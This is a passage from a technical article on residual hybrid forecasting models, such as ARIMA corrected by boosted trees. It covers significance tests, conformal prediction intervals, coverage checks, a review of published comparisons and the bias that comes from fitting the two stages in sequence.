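*Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (Shukla, 2025) compared a seasonal ARIMA model with XGBoost on a classic series of monthly airline passengers. Both models trained on data from 1949 to 1958 and forecast 1959 and 1960. XGBoost forecast passenger numbers directly, with no base model. Its root mean squared error was 12.97 thousand passengers, 2% lower than ARIMA's 13.25 thousand. The difference was not statistically significant (Diebold–Mariano statistic 1.24, reported p-value 0.18).

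The 95% intervals for the two errors were 9.9 to 15.6 and 10.4 to 15.8, which overlap almost entirely. Shukla computed them by resampling blocks of 12 months, but the 24-month test contains only two separate blocks of that length, so even these wide intervals are based on very little data. If the gain and its variability stayed the same, the statistic would reach 1.96 after about 60 months. In a side comparison, exponential smoothing had an error of 11.90, lower than both.

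The paper's numbers are useful only as illustration. It gives the highest monthly total as 622 thousand in one place and 243 thousand in another. The series also kept growing through the test years, so trees trained on its level should have fallen well short of the later peaks.

### Many series, horizons and candidates

More series give more evidence, but not in proportion to their number. If the differences L for 100 shops have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, because the same heatwave or holiday affects them all, the shops provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. A simple safeguard is to average L across the shops at each origin and run the test on the resulting sequence. The forecaster should first divide each shop's errors by a measure of its scale, such as the naive forecast's error in the training data, or the largest shops will dominate the averages.

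An average can also hide opposite effects. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) gives the example of two forecasters who differ only in whether they estimate an intercept. Estimating it helps for the series that need one and adds noise for the rest. A correction for promotions may help the shops that run them and harm the others, so the forecaster should report both the overall average and the results for groups chosen before the test.

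Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, distinguishes two ways a method can be better across horizons. A method with *uniform* superiority is more accurate at every horizon, while one with *average* superiority may be less accurate at some horizons if it gains enough at others. Ben Taieb and Hyndman's hybrid had the lowest average error on monthly data but the highest error at one month ahead, so it could pass only the average test. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, found that Quaedvlieg's test of uniform superiority has badly wrong rejection rates. Their corrected version compares the smallest Diebold–Mariano statistic across horizons with the ordinary normal critical value.

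Boosted trees that train on random samples of rows or columns give slightly different forecasts with each random seed. If the gain from the correction is no larger than the spread between seeds, one run can't show it. The best practice is to fit the trees with, say, ten seeds, average their forecasts and test the average, provided that the forecaster will also use the average in practice. A test over time is still needed, because all ten runs are tested on the same weeks and can show similar gains that disappear the following year.

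Trying many hybrids on the same test period makes the best one look better than it is, just as tuning on that period does. If 20 hybrids are no better than the base model and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. A bootstrap can account for this. The forecaster shifts each hybrid's differences so that they average zero, resamples blocks of the test period many times, and records the best hybrid's apparent gain each time. The actual best gain should be larger than nearly all of these. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) compares several models with another method, the *model confidence set*, which discards models until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable. The set often includes a simple model alongside the apparent winner. The same paper counts how often a test picks the wrong model as significantly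 better, an error to watch for when the true difference is small.

### Why the base model's intervals no longer apply

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Its *coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Statistical software gives intervals for ARIMA models and regressions automatically, but these describe the base model's errors. Shifting the base model's interval by the correction doesn't account for how the correction changes those errors, often unevenly. For example, it might improve Saturday forecasts and add noise to weekday forecasts.

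Using the hybrid's own training residuals is worse. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 100, the corrected forecasts had an error variance of 104. Suppose boosting has fitted some of the noise, so the training residuals have a variance of only 60. A nominal 90% interval computed from that variance, assuming normal errors, would be the forecast ±12.7 and would cover about 79% of new outcomes.

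Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, note that studies of hybrids in their field have almost exclusively reported point accuracy. Their hybrid feeds the parameters of statistical volatility models into a neural network instead of correcting residuals, but their method of building prediction intervals would also suit a residual hybrid. The method simulates many future paths. For each day of a path, it adds a random shock to the forecast and treats the sum as an observation when forecasting the next day. The 5% and 95% points of the resulting distribution form the interval.

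Simulation also avoids the error that comes from running trees recursively, because each path gives the trees a possible residual instead of the average one. Parrella and Wu's basic version drew shocks from a normal distribution. In tests that included four US stock indices from 2020 to 2025, coverage was closest to the target when they drew shocks from the observed errors, which allows for occasional extreme days, and then widened the resulting intervals. For a residual hybrid, the shocks should come from out-of-sample errors.

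### Intervals from rolling errors

The simplest method needs no simulation and no assumption about the shape of the errors. It uses the errors that the complete hybrid made in rolling-origin evaluation, and statisticians call it *split conformal prediction*. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, describes the version for several horizons:

1. Forecast from many past origins and store the absolute errors separately for each horizon.
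2. Sort the n errors for one horizon from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval, take the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. The interval is the forecast ± q.
5. Add each new error when its outcome becomes known, and recompute q.

With 52 errors, q is the 48th smallest. With fewer than nine, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the method can't produce a 90% interval. In the bakery's timetable, the 52 weeks of base-model residuals can't be used here because the trees were trained on them. Each test origin gives one error per horizon, so the owner needs a year of origins to collect 52 errors for each horizon.

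The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the order of the errors carries no information, so that the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Time series break this condition when errors drift or the market changes, but the method has still done well in practice. Sabashvili compared eight kinds of interval around ARIMA forecasts for more than 3,000 monthly sales series, up to 12 months ahead. The rolling method reached 90% coverage and had the best combination of coverage and width. ARIMA's own intervals also reached 90% and came second, so a base model's intervals can work well for its own forecasts.

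Three methods covered less than 90% of outcomes. The worst uses a flexible learner to predict the size of the next errors from recent ones, much like the second stage of a hybrid. Another, built into a forecasting library, computes its errors over several past windows. *pyconformal* (2026) gives a likely reason for this second method's low coverage. With only 10 windows, 90% intervals of this type covered about 80% of outcomes, because the software interpolated to a value just above the second largest error when it needed the largest. On a series of river data, coverage was 63.4% with the library's default setting, 79.5% with 10 windows and 90.0% when the program recalibrated at every forecast origin on all the errors known by then. Recalibrating takes under a tenth of a second per series because it does not refit the model.

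If errors may change suddenly, the forecaster can adjust the target after each outcome:

next α = α now + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here α is the share of outcomes meant to fall outside the interval, "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside it and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.05 and a 90% interval, a miss raises the next interval's level to 94.5% and a hit lowers it to 89.5%. This *adaptive conformal* method also reached 90% in Sabashvili's comparison, but its intervals scored worse than the plain rolling method's.

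Each of these intervals applies to a single period. If the owner wants a 90% chance that all twelve monthly outcomes fall inside their ranges, a safe rule is to allow each month a twelfth of the 10% chance of a miss. That requires at least 119 errors per horizon, far more than most monthly series provide.

### Intervals that widen when the forecast is harder

A single value of q gives every day's interval the same width. Suppose the bakery's errors have a standard deviation of 10 loaves on six days of the week and 40 on Saturdays. An interval of ±23 covers 90% of all days, but about 98% of the quiet days and only 43% of Saturdays. Covering 90% of each would take about ±16 on quiet days and ±66 on Saturdays. *LoBoost* (2026) describes this weakness for boosted trees and proposes computing q separately for each group of similar cases that the trees have already formed. But narrow groups contain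 few errors. In *Adaptive Multi-Scale Forecasting and Gate-Localized Conformal Prediction for Multivariate Nonstationary Time Series* (2026), the widths from some strongly localized methods varied noticeably more between repeated runs, especially at long horizons.

*Quantile boosting* trains trees to predict a chosen percentile instead of the mean. For the 95th percentile, the loss adds 0.95 for each loaf by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each loaf by which it falls short, so the best prediction is one that only 5% of outcomes exceed. In a hybrid, one set of trees predicts the 5th percentile of the residual and another predicts the 95th. Adding each to the base forecast gives the two ends of the interval. Because the two sets of trees are trained separately, the lower end can be above the upper. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning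 and Weather Ensembles* (2026) sorts the predicted percentiles to fix this.

The same paper points out that quantile models do not guarantee their coverage, and adds a conformal step. On data kept out of the fitting, the forecaster records how far each outcome fell outside its interval, counting distances as negative for outcomes inside it. Each end of a new interval is then moved outward by the value at the position in step 3 above. If the trees give 230 to 270 loaves and that value is 8, the final interval is 222 to 278. A negative value shrinks the interval. This combination probably suits hybrids best when there are several hundred errors, since the width can vary with the inputs and the conformal step widens intervals that are too narrow. With a few dozen errors, the constant ±q is safer.

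### Checking coverage and width

Coverage is easy to compute, but estimating it precisely takes many forecasts. With 100 independent forecasts, a true 90% interval will usually cover between 84% and 96% of outcomes, and with 52, between about 82% and 98%. Errors that cluster in time widen those ranges. A year of weekly forecasts can therefore reveal that a nominal 90% interval covers only 70% of outcomes, but not that it covers 85%.

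Overall coverage can look right while the intervals fail for months at a time. In an example with data from New South Wales, *conformalForecast* (2026) reports coverage close to 90% over the whole test, but coverage over the latest 100 intervals varied considerably. Plotting this rolling coverage for each horizon shows when the intervals failed. The forecaster should also check coverage on the days that matter most, such as promotions.

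With many series, some may have far lower coverage than the average. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), which includes LightGBM among its forecasters, therefore reports the coverage of the worst-covered tenth of the series. Chance puts this figure below the target even for perfect intervals. With 50 independent forecasts per series, it would be about 82% for intervals that cover 90%, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for judging a single method.

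Width matters too, because a range of 0 to 1,000 loaves has excellent coverage but is useless. The *Winkler score* measures both coverage and width. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval if the outcome falls outside, and lower is better. If the bakery sells 275 loaves, the interval from 230 to 270 scores 40 + 20 × 5 = 140, and the interval from 222 to 278 scores 56. If it sells 250, the scores are 40 and 56. The forecaster can average the score over the test period to compare the hybrid's intervals fairly with the base model's, and can test the differences in the same way as the squared errors.

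## How have residual hybrids done against single models?

Many published tests of residual hybrids do not compare the hybrid with both the base model alone and the second-stage learner alone, so they cannot show whether both steps were needed.

### Three classic series

Zhang tested an ARIMA model corrected by a small neural network on three series common in statistics papers: yearly sunspot counts, yearly numbers of lynx trapped in northern Canada, and the weekly exchange rate between the British pound and the US dollar. The hybrid was more accurate than either model alone on all three.

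Büyükşahin and Ertekin (2018), in *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data*, reran Zhang's method on the same series and added daily electricity prices from Turkey's intraday market. They forecast one step ahead, tested each part of the hybrid alone, and averaged the network's results over 50 runs. The table shows mean squared errors.

| Series | ARIMA alone | Neural network alone | Zhang's hybrid |
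|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 307 | 353 | 289 |
| Lynx (logarithms) | 0.0231 | 0.0241 | 0.0173 |
| Exchange rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 3.53 | 3.47 | 3.45 |
| Electricity price | 653 | 617 | 594 |

The hybrid had the lowest squared error on every series, beating the better single model by 25% on lynx, 6% on sunspots, 4% on electricity prices and 0.5% on the exchange rate. The network alone had a slightly lower absolute error than the hybrid on the exchange rate. The best ARIMA model for that series was a random walk, and the correction cut the random walk's squared error by only 2%.

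The largest gain is also the least certain, because the lynx test has only 14 forecasts. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and their errors are normal, independent over time and correlated at 0.9 between the models. With 14 forecasts, the ratio of their mean squared errors has a standard error of about 23%, so a gain of 25% could easily be luck.

Büyükşahin and Ertekin also propose their own hybrid, in which the network takes the ARIMA forecast, past residuals and past values as inputs and predicts the series directly. Its squared error was 2% to 33% lower than that of Zhang's hybrid on all four series. They then split each series into slow and fast components before forecasting, which cut the squared error of every method by 43% to 90%. ARIMA's error on the exchange rate fell from 3.53 to 0.36. Nobody can forecast a major exchange rate that well, so the decomposition almost certainly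 used values from the test period.

### Nine monthly series

Taşkaya Temizel and Ahmad (2005) reported in *Are ARIMA neural network hybrids better than single models?* that the nonlinear part can make ARIMA-neural network hybrids worse. In their tests on economic and financial series, a plain autoregression corrected by a network also beat a more complex hybrid. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey then extended the comparison to nine monthly US series, five for retail sales with 120 observations each and four for industrial production with 384 to 660.

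They removed the trend from each series, fitted an autoregression and trained a neural network on its residuals. They tried 256 network designs, each with 30 random starts, and also tested each part alone. The test forecasts were one step ahead and covered the last 12 months. The table gives the root mean squared errors, and its last column compares the hybrid with the better single model.

| Series | Autoregression | Network | Hybrid | Difference |
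|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retail | 551.8 | 628.7 | 726.6 | +32% |
| Hardware | 25.75 | 35.70 | 25.39 | −1% |
| Clothing | 350.5 | 372.5 | 381.8 | +9% |
| Furniture | 179.7 | 173.1 | 173.0 | 0% |
| Bookstores | 111.2 | 91.5 | 99.3 | +9% |
| Durable goods | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.71 | 0% |
| Fuels | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.52 | −1% |
| Consumer goods | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.98 | +1% |
| Total production | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.83 | −2% |

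The hybrid beat the autoregression on six of the nine series, but it never beat the better single model by more than about 2%. On total retail sales, its error was 32% higher than the autoregression's. Where the hybrid did worse, the autoregression's residuals looked random, and the network predicted them less accurately than a constant zero would have.

The comparison even seems to have favoured the hybrid. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey appear to have picked the best of the 256 network designs by their errors on the test months, which lowers the measured error of every method that contains a network but not that of the autoregression. With only 12 test months, though, differences of 1% or 2% don't show which method is better.

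Where residual hybrids have failed to beat single models, the residuals may have contained no pattern, or the linear and nonlinear parts may have multiplied instead of adding up. Taking logarithms can deal with the second problem, but if the residuals contain no pattern, there is nothing to correct.

### Electricity demand in 20 zones

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012 asked teams to predict hourly electricity demand in 20 zones, both for a coming week and for past weeks that the organisers had removed from the records. Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude (2014), in *GEFCom2012*, describe the entry of their team, tololo. It builds a forecast in three layers:

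1. An additive model, which is a sum of smooth curves, explains monthly demand by the month and the temperature. A smoothed version of what remains is the trend.
2. For each zone and each hour of the day, another additive model explains the detrended demand by the type of day, recent temperatures and the time of year.
3. A random forest predicts the residuals of the second layer from the calendar and the temperatures at all weather stations.

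The third layer is a local correction, trained on only four weeks (672 hours) of data per zone. These are the four weeks before a future week, or the two weeks on each side of a missing past week. The forest can therefore pick up a recent change that the other two layers, fitted to several years of data, would average away.

To test the method, Nedellec and colleagues randomly chose one week per month of 2007, left those weeks out of the fitting and predicted them. The forest reduced the root mean squared error by about 5% on average for missing past weeks, with improvements in 19 of the 20 zones, and by about 4% for future weeks, with improvements in 16. It did worst in a zone where demand hardly responds to temperature, raising the error by 17% for past weeks and 7% for future weeks.

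The error for the total of all 20 zones fell from 58,164 to 53,537 kilowatts, or 8%. This improvement was larger than the average zone's, probably because the forest removed errors that many zones shared. Such errors add up in the total, whereas errors specific to one zone partly cancel.

Nedellec and colleagues call the 5% gain "rather marginal" for the full model but necessary for a better competition score. They tested the base model alone but not the forest alone, so the results do not show how much the two additive models contributed. But the forest could hardly have replaced them, since four weeks of data cannot show how demand responds to a cold winter.

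The tests used measured temperatures, but in the competition the team had to forecast the temperatures for the future week. It chose among several temperature forecasts by their scores on the public leaderboard, and believes it overfitted as a result. A poor temperature forecast can easily cancel out a 5% gain from the correction.

*Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) compared models on a seven-day forecast of electricity load. A hybrid that combined ARIMA with a support vector machine instead of boosted trees had an average error of 2.09%, against 2.33% for XGBoost alone. One week of data is too little to tell which is more accurate.

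### Mortality forecasts with boosted trees

Life insurers and pension funds forecast death rates with the Lee–Carter model. Its formula for the death rate at age a in year t is

log(death rate) = level(a) + sensitivity(a) × index(t)

so one index per country and sex drives the rates at every age. Deprez, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2017), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Mortality Modeling*, used trees to find out where this formula fails. They applied one step of Poisson tree boosting to Swiss data from 1876 to 2014, with the Lee–Carter forecast of deaths as the exposure. Many of the first splits separated people by year of birth, which the formula ignores.

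They repeated the exercise with the Renshaw–Haberman model, which adds a term for the year of birth. The trees now made far fewer changes because the base model already captured the pattern. Above the age of 60, they did not change any rate by more than 5% except in 1918, the year of the Spanish flu. Deprez and colleagues did not test forecasts.

In *Advanced Techniques in Mortality Trend Estimation* (2023), Nalmpatian, Heumann and Pilz fitted Lee–Carter mortality models for men and women in Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States, mostly to data from 1950 to 2010. They then estimated a multiplicative correction from age, year and year of birth, using a single decision tree, a random forest or boosted trees. The table shows the average change in root mean squared error relative to Lee–Carter across the ten populations for the test period, 2011 to 2019.

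| Correction | Fitted years | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | −52% | +1% |
| Random forest | −40% | −35% |
| Boosted trees | −77% | −32% |

The single tree halved the error on the fitted years but did not reduce it on later years. Boosted trees had by far the best fit, but the random forest forecast slightly better. The forest's correction reduced the test error in all ten populations, and boosted trees reduced it in nine. Boosted trees cut the test error by 52% for American women but only 6% for American men, and raised it by 7% for Finnish men.

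These are the largest gains from boosted trees in any of the forecasting comparisons here, but the correction may not account for all of them. Trees cannot predict how a correction will change in future years, so Nalmpatian and colleagues used them to adjust the past rates and then extended the adjusted rates with an ARIMA model. A standard Lee–Carter forecast starts from the fitted rate in the last year, so if that rate is 10% too high, the whole forecast starts 10% too high. The trees correct this starting point, but starting from the last observed rates would also correct it and is much simpler. The study includes neither that simpler fix nor the trees alone.

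Nalmpatian and colleagues chose a single model for their final forecasts, an additive model that fits a smooth surface over age and year. They kept the trees to diagnose weaknesses. They tested the additive model on 2016 to 2019 but the trees on 2011 to 2019, so the two sets of errors cannot be compared directly.

### A linear model corrected by XGBoost

Goulet Coulombe notes that two-step procedures are common in applied work partly because users of XGBoost and LightGBM usually have to choose between boosting trees and boosting linear terms. A forecaster who wants both often fits the linear model first. *TS2Vec-Ensemble* (Niroshan and Thayasivam, November 2025) included a hybrid of this kind in a comparison, and it did badly.

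The data are two hourly series and one 15-minute series from electricity transformers. The base model is a linear regression on past values, rolling averages and standard deviations, and sine and cosine terms for the daily and weekly cycles. XGBoost predicts its residuals, with a separate model for each horizon. The main comparison is with TS2Vec, a neural network that learns to represent each time step of a series as 320 numbers. A penalised linear regression then forecasts from those numbers.

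| Data set | TS2Vec | Linear model + XGBoost | Average of two TS2Vec forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.110 | 0.370 | 0.105 |
| ETTh2 (hourly) | 0.170 | 0.197 | 0.161 |
| ETTm1 (15 minutes) | 0.069 | 0.168 | 0.063 |
| All | 0.116 | 0.245 | 0.110 |

The figures are mean squared errors, averaged over five horizons. The last column is for the method Niroshan and Thayasivam propose, a weighted average of two forecasts from the same network, one of which also uses the time of day.

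The hybrid's error was more than twice that of TS2Vec. It was lower in only two of the 15 combinations of data set and horizon, both on ETTh2. On the 15-minute data the gap widened with the horizon, from 20% at six hours to 162% at seven days.

Niroshan and Thayasivam blame the hand-made inputs for the poor average. They also cite one of the two good results, on ETTh2 at 48 hours, as support for splitting a forecast into a simple model and a correction. Neither claim can be checked, because they did not test the linear model or XGBoost alone. If the linear regression alone had scored 0.40, the trees would have removed almost 40% of its error, but if it had scored 0.20, they would have increased the error.

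The 12-month training period may also have hurt the hybrid. The data included each season only once, so the base model could not separate seasonal changes from lasting ones. The same 12 months were enough for TS2Vec, however, so the short training period does not fully explain the hybrid's result.

The tests on French motor insurance and credit scoring described earlier compared the hybrid with each of its parts alone, and in both, XGBoost alone did about as well as the hybrid. Both tests had plenty of data and did not require extrapolating a trend, so the trees could learn the patterns the base model captured.

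Hossain, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Herd-Level Cattle Growth Pattern and Weight Gain*, compared four families of hybrids, one of which fitted residuals, on 21,406 weekly observations of 686 animals on an Australian farm. The best model was a cascade rather than a residual hybrid. It passed data through boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network in turn, and had a typical error of 21 kilograms.

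The study compared its hybrid with ARIMA and two neural networks for sequences. It did not include a single boosted model, the obvious alternative for a table of ages, past weights, rainfall and temperatures. The ARIMA model used only weekly herd averages, without the weather or the animals' ages, so a hybrid that beats it may do so because of its extra inputs rather than its hybrid design.

### Physical models as the base

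In hydrology and farming, the base model is often a set of equations for how water moves, and the second step corrects the errors they leave. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026) uses this approach to forecast soil moisture 24 hours ahead. The paper discusses the second step, which it calls a "corrector", together with boosting, but does not specify which learner produced the reported results. The table shows each model's percentage reduction in error relative to the same reference forecast.

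| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Physical model alone | 3.1% |
| Physical model + untuned corrector | 4.6% |
| Tuned random forest alone | 8.4% |
| Physical model + tuned corrector | 9.4% |
| Physical model alone, with actual rainfall | 23.8% |
| Physical model + corrector, with actual rainfall | 33.4% |

The tuned hybrid's error was 6.5% lower than the physical model's but only 1% lower than the random forest's. Tuning mattered more than the hybrid design. Before tuning, the hybrid only matched an untuned forest. The paper describes the margin over a well-tuned black box as narrow.

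The last two rows use the rainfall that actually fell, which nobody knows a day ahead. The hybrid's error was about a quarter lower with this data than with the information available in practice, so better rainfall forecasts would help far more than a better corrector. An abstract may report either version of a hybrid, so it is worth checking which one it describes.

For river flow, the correction has usually been an LSTM. *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025), a review, describes hybrids in which the network predicts a process-based model's errors from weather data and the model's own output. In one study it covers, the correction improved forecasts in a wide range of river basins, especially where the process-based model had been poor and there was more error to correct. This does not show that the hybrid beat an LSTM trained directly on river flow, which would not depend on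 the process-based model.

*The Utility of Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Solar Power Production Forecasting* (2026) compares a physical model alone, a neural network alone, the same network with the physical model's output as an extra input, and the same network trained on the physical model's residuals. Because the last three setups use the same network, differences between them come from how it uses the physics. Few studies of boosted trees make these comparisons, although the extra runs would take little compute.

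In one test on weather data, the hybrid's advantage depended on the error measure. *Hybrid SARIMA LSTM Model for Local Weather Forecasting* (2026) forecasts daily temperature with a seasonal ARIMA model and an LSTM correction, and tests the hybrid and each model alone on the last 293 days of data. The hybrid's average absolute error was 2.41°C, 9% lower than the seasonal ARIMA model's 2.65°C, but its root mean squared error was almost the same, at 3.33°C against 3.34°C. Squared error gives large misses more weight, so the correction seems to have improved forecasts on ordinary days and done nothing, or some harm, on the days when the base model was furthest off.

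### Time-series foundation models

*Time-series foundation models*, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, are large neural networks trained on huge collections of series. They can forecast a new series from its recent values without further fitting. One can serve as a hybrid's base model or as an alternative to the hybrid.

Foundation models used as base models have mostly been paired with simple correctors. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* reviews several, including a linear adapter that separates trend from seasonal pattern and a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. One reason to keep the corrector simple is that a user often has only a few weeks or months of the foundation model's errors to train it on.

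*Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) corrects five foundation models as new data arrive, without access to their internals. Its correctors include exponential smoothing of past errors and ridge regression. In one set of results on five data sets, correction lowered the error in 20 of 25 combinations of model and data set. The table gives the average change for each data set over the five models.

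| Data set | Average change in error | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | −3.6% | −6.7% to +2.9% |
| ETTh2 | +0.3% | −1.4% to +2.9% |
| ETTm1 | −12.2% | −19.7% to −5.1% |
| ETTm2 | −12.9% | −19.1% to −7.6% |
| Exchange rates | −4.9% | −11.1% to +1.4% |

The hourly series (ETTh1 and ETTh2) and the 15-minute series (ETTm1 and ETTm2) come from the same electrical transformers. The correction gained much more on the 15-minute data, probably because new errors arrive four times as often and the latest error is a better predictor of the next one. The five losses were at most 2.9%, and three of them came from ETTh2.

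A foundation model can also correct the base model. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) sets up two hybrids for a university building, one in which a ridge regression corrects TimesFM and one in which TimesFM forecasts the regression's residuals. The second resembles Zhang's design, but uses a pretrained network instead of a small one that has to learn from the residuals of a single series.

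Two features of the setup are worth copying. A correction fitted at a given hour uses only errors already known at that hour, and XGBoost gets the same 30 inputs as the other regression methods, including weather and calendar data. The study uses boosted trees as a competitor to the hybrid, not as its second stage.

To be worth choosing, a hybrid of a regression and boosted trees now has to beat a foundation model, which needs no fitting, as well as the base model, the trees alone and the naive forecast. Comparisons from before about 2024 could not include foundation models.

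### Where the gains were large, small or absent

The table lists the comparisons by what they tested. "Better part" means the more accurate of the base model and the learner alone.

| Study | Correction | Tests base alone | Tests learner alone | Hybrid's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalmpatian and colleagues, mortality | Boosted trees | Yes | No | Error 32% below the base |
| Gawłowski and Wang, motor claims | Boosted trees | Yes | Yes | Deviance 8% below the base, 1% above the better part |
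| Kanziga and colleagues, credit scoring | Boosted trees | Yes | Yes | Ranks people about as well as the better part |
| Niroshan and Thayasivam, transformers | Boosted trees | No | No | Squared error 2.1 times the rival's |
| Nedellec and colleagues, electricity | Random forest | Yes | No | Error 4–5% below the base |
| Smart irrigation study, soil moisture | Unnamed corrector | Yes | Random forest | Error 1% below the better part |
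| Büyükşahin and Ertekin, four series | Neural network | Yes | Yes | Squared error 0.5–25% below the better part |
| Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, nine series | Neural network | Yes | Yes | Error from 2% below to 32% above the better part |

Hybrids made large gains where the base model had an obvious weakness. Lee–Carter has no term for year of birth, the motor insurance GLM had little preparation, and some of the river models were poor. The regression-enhanced random forests described earlier also did much better than plain forests, but there the weakness was in the forest, which cannot extrapolate beyond the range of its training data.

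Residual hybrids gained little when the base model was already good. The forest improved on the tololo team's additive models by about 5%, and splines added about 0.01 to the average R² of linear forecasts for US economic series. A hybrid's gain over the better of its two parts was often close to zero. Corrections made forecasts worse on short series, where the network had about 100 noisy residuals to learn from.

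**Weak benchmarks** explain some of the most impressive figures. Zhang and Qi tested a hybrid of ARIMA and a neural network on the nine monthly series before Taskaya-Temizel and Casey used them. For total industrial production, their ARIMA model had an error of 8.94 and their hybrid 0.85, an apparent gain of 90%. But a plain autoregression on the differenced series, with 15 past values, also scores 0.85, so the gain didn't require a second model. For consumer goods, the apparent gain of 83% shrinks to 30% against the plain autoregression, and even that compares Zhang and Qi's best run with a model fitted once.

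A strong single model can also outperform other kinds of combination. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) combines several models to forecast 94 measurements of intensive care patients. After the study added LightGBM, with a separate model for each measurement and seven simple inputs, an equal-weight average of all the models did worse than LightGBM alone. Combining models still helped, by 5.3%, only when the weights were fitted separately for each measurement. The study tested averaging rather than residual correction, but a residual hybrid that hasn't been compared with a boosted model alone might also turn out to be worse than one.

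Most of the small gains are unproven because they come from **single splits** of the data. The nine monthly series have 12 test months each, the lynx series has 14 test years and the smart-grid study has one test week. Even careful studies can have little test data. *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* (Contini, Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2025) compares a seasonal ARIMA model, an LSTM and a hybrid of the two on fuel sales in Copenhagen. It updates the models after each forecast, as a distributor would, but its 90 days of test data allow only three 30-day forecasts.

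Gains that hold across many series or zones are more believable than a gain on one long series with one split, even when the series or zones are related. The tololo correction helped in at least 16 of 20 zones. In the mortality study, the random forest helped in all ten populations and boosted trees in nine. Neighbouring zones share weather and countries share medical progress, so there are fewer independent tests here than the 20 zones and ten populations.

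**Selective publication** is harder to measure. Suppose that many researchers build hybrids that are only as accurate as their base models, and that each researcher runs one test, which measures the difference with a standard error of 3%. Half of the hybrids will appear to win, by 2.4% on average. If only those results are published, it will look as if hybrids reliably gain 2% to 3%.

The studies here partly fit that picture. Zhang's hybrid won in the paper that introduced it, but when Büyükşahin and Ertekin used it as a benchmark for their own method, it had a higher squared error than their method on every series. The linear model with XGBoost, which lost clearly on the transformer data, appears in print only because it was a rejected alternative in a paper about something else. This pattern may be partly because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

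The insurance and credit studies are exceptions, because both report that their own hybrid failed to beat XGBoost alone. Both teams wanted a model they could explain to a regulator, so matching XGBoost was a success.

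## Should the two models be fitted in sequence or together?

A residual hybrid fits its base model first and does not refit it when the trees are added. Goulet Coulombe objects to this order. Because the base model is fitted first and at full strength, its coefficients absorb any effect that its inputs share with the trees' inputs, and the trees may have little left to learn. The forecaster also has to decide beforehand which effects are linear.

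### How a shared effect ends up in the base model

Suppose an ice cream shop has records for 100 days. It sells 100 units on a mild day in term time. Hot weather adds 20 units and a school holiday adds 30. Forty of the 50 hot days are holidays, as are 10 of the 50 mild days. The base model uses only the weather, and the trees use only the holidays.

Sales average 144 on hot days and 106 on mild days, so the base model estimates the effect of heat as 38 units instead of the true 20. The extra 18 units come from holidays. The residuals left for the trees differ by only 19.2 units on average between holidays and other days, although the true holiday effect is 30.

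| Kind of day | Days | Sales | Base forecast | Hybrid forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, holiday | 40 | 150 | 144 | 153.6 |
| Hot, term time | 10 | 120 | 144 | 134.4 |
| Mild, holiday | 10 | 130 | 106 | 115.6 |
| Mild, term time | 40 | 100 | 106 | 96.4 |

The hybrid's root mean squared error is 7.2 units, even though these sales contain no noise and one regression on both inputs would forecast every day exactly. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the second step recovers only a fraction 1 − ρ² of its input's effect. Here ρ is 0.6, so the fraction is 64%. Reversing the order, with holidays in the base model and weather in the trees, would reduce the error to 4.8.

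Researchers who use regressions to measure effects have long complained about this problem. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, criticised ecologists for regressing residuals on a second variable instead of putting both variables in one regression. *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* (2018) shows that the same practice in accounting and finance research produces biased coefficients and standard errors. According to *On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables* (2022), this can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist and miss ones that do. A forecaster doesn't need the right coefficients if the two models' predictions add up to the right forecast, but in the ice cream shop example the total is wrong too.

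The first of two easy repairs is to give the trees the base model's inputs as well as their own. The base model's residuals in the table are exactly a constant, plus −18 on a hot day and +30 on a holiday, and single-split trees can fit that. The trees then have to estimate two effects instead of one, which adds some error. They also cannot correct a wrong trend beyond the last date in the data, as with the shop whose late promotions looked like growth.

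The other repair is *backfitting*, in which the forecaster subtracts the trees' correction from sales, refits the base model to the result, refits the trees to the new residuals, and repeats.

| Round | Heat effect | Holiday effect | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 28.6 | 0.9 |
| True value | 20 | 30 | 0 |

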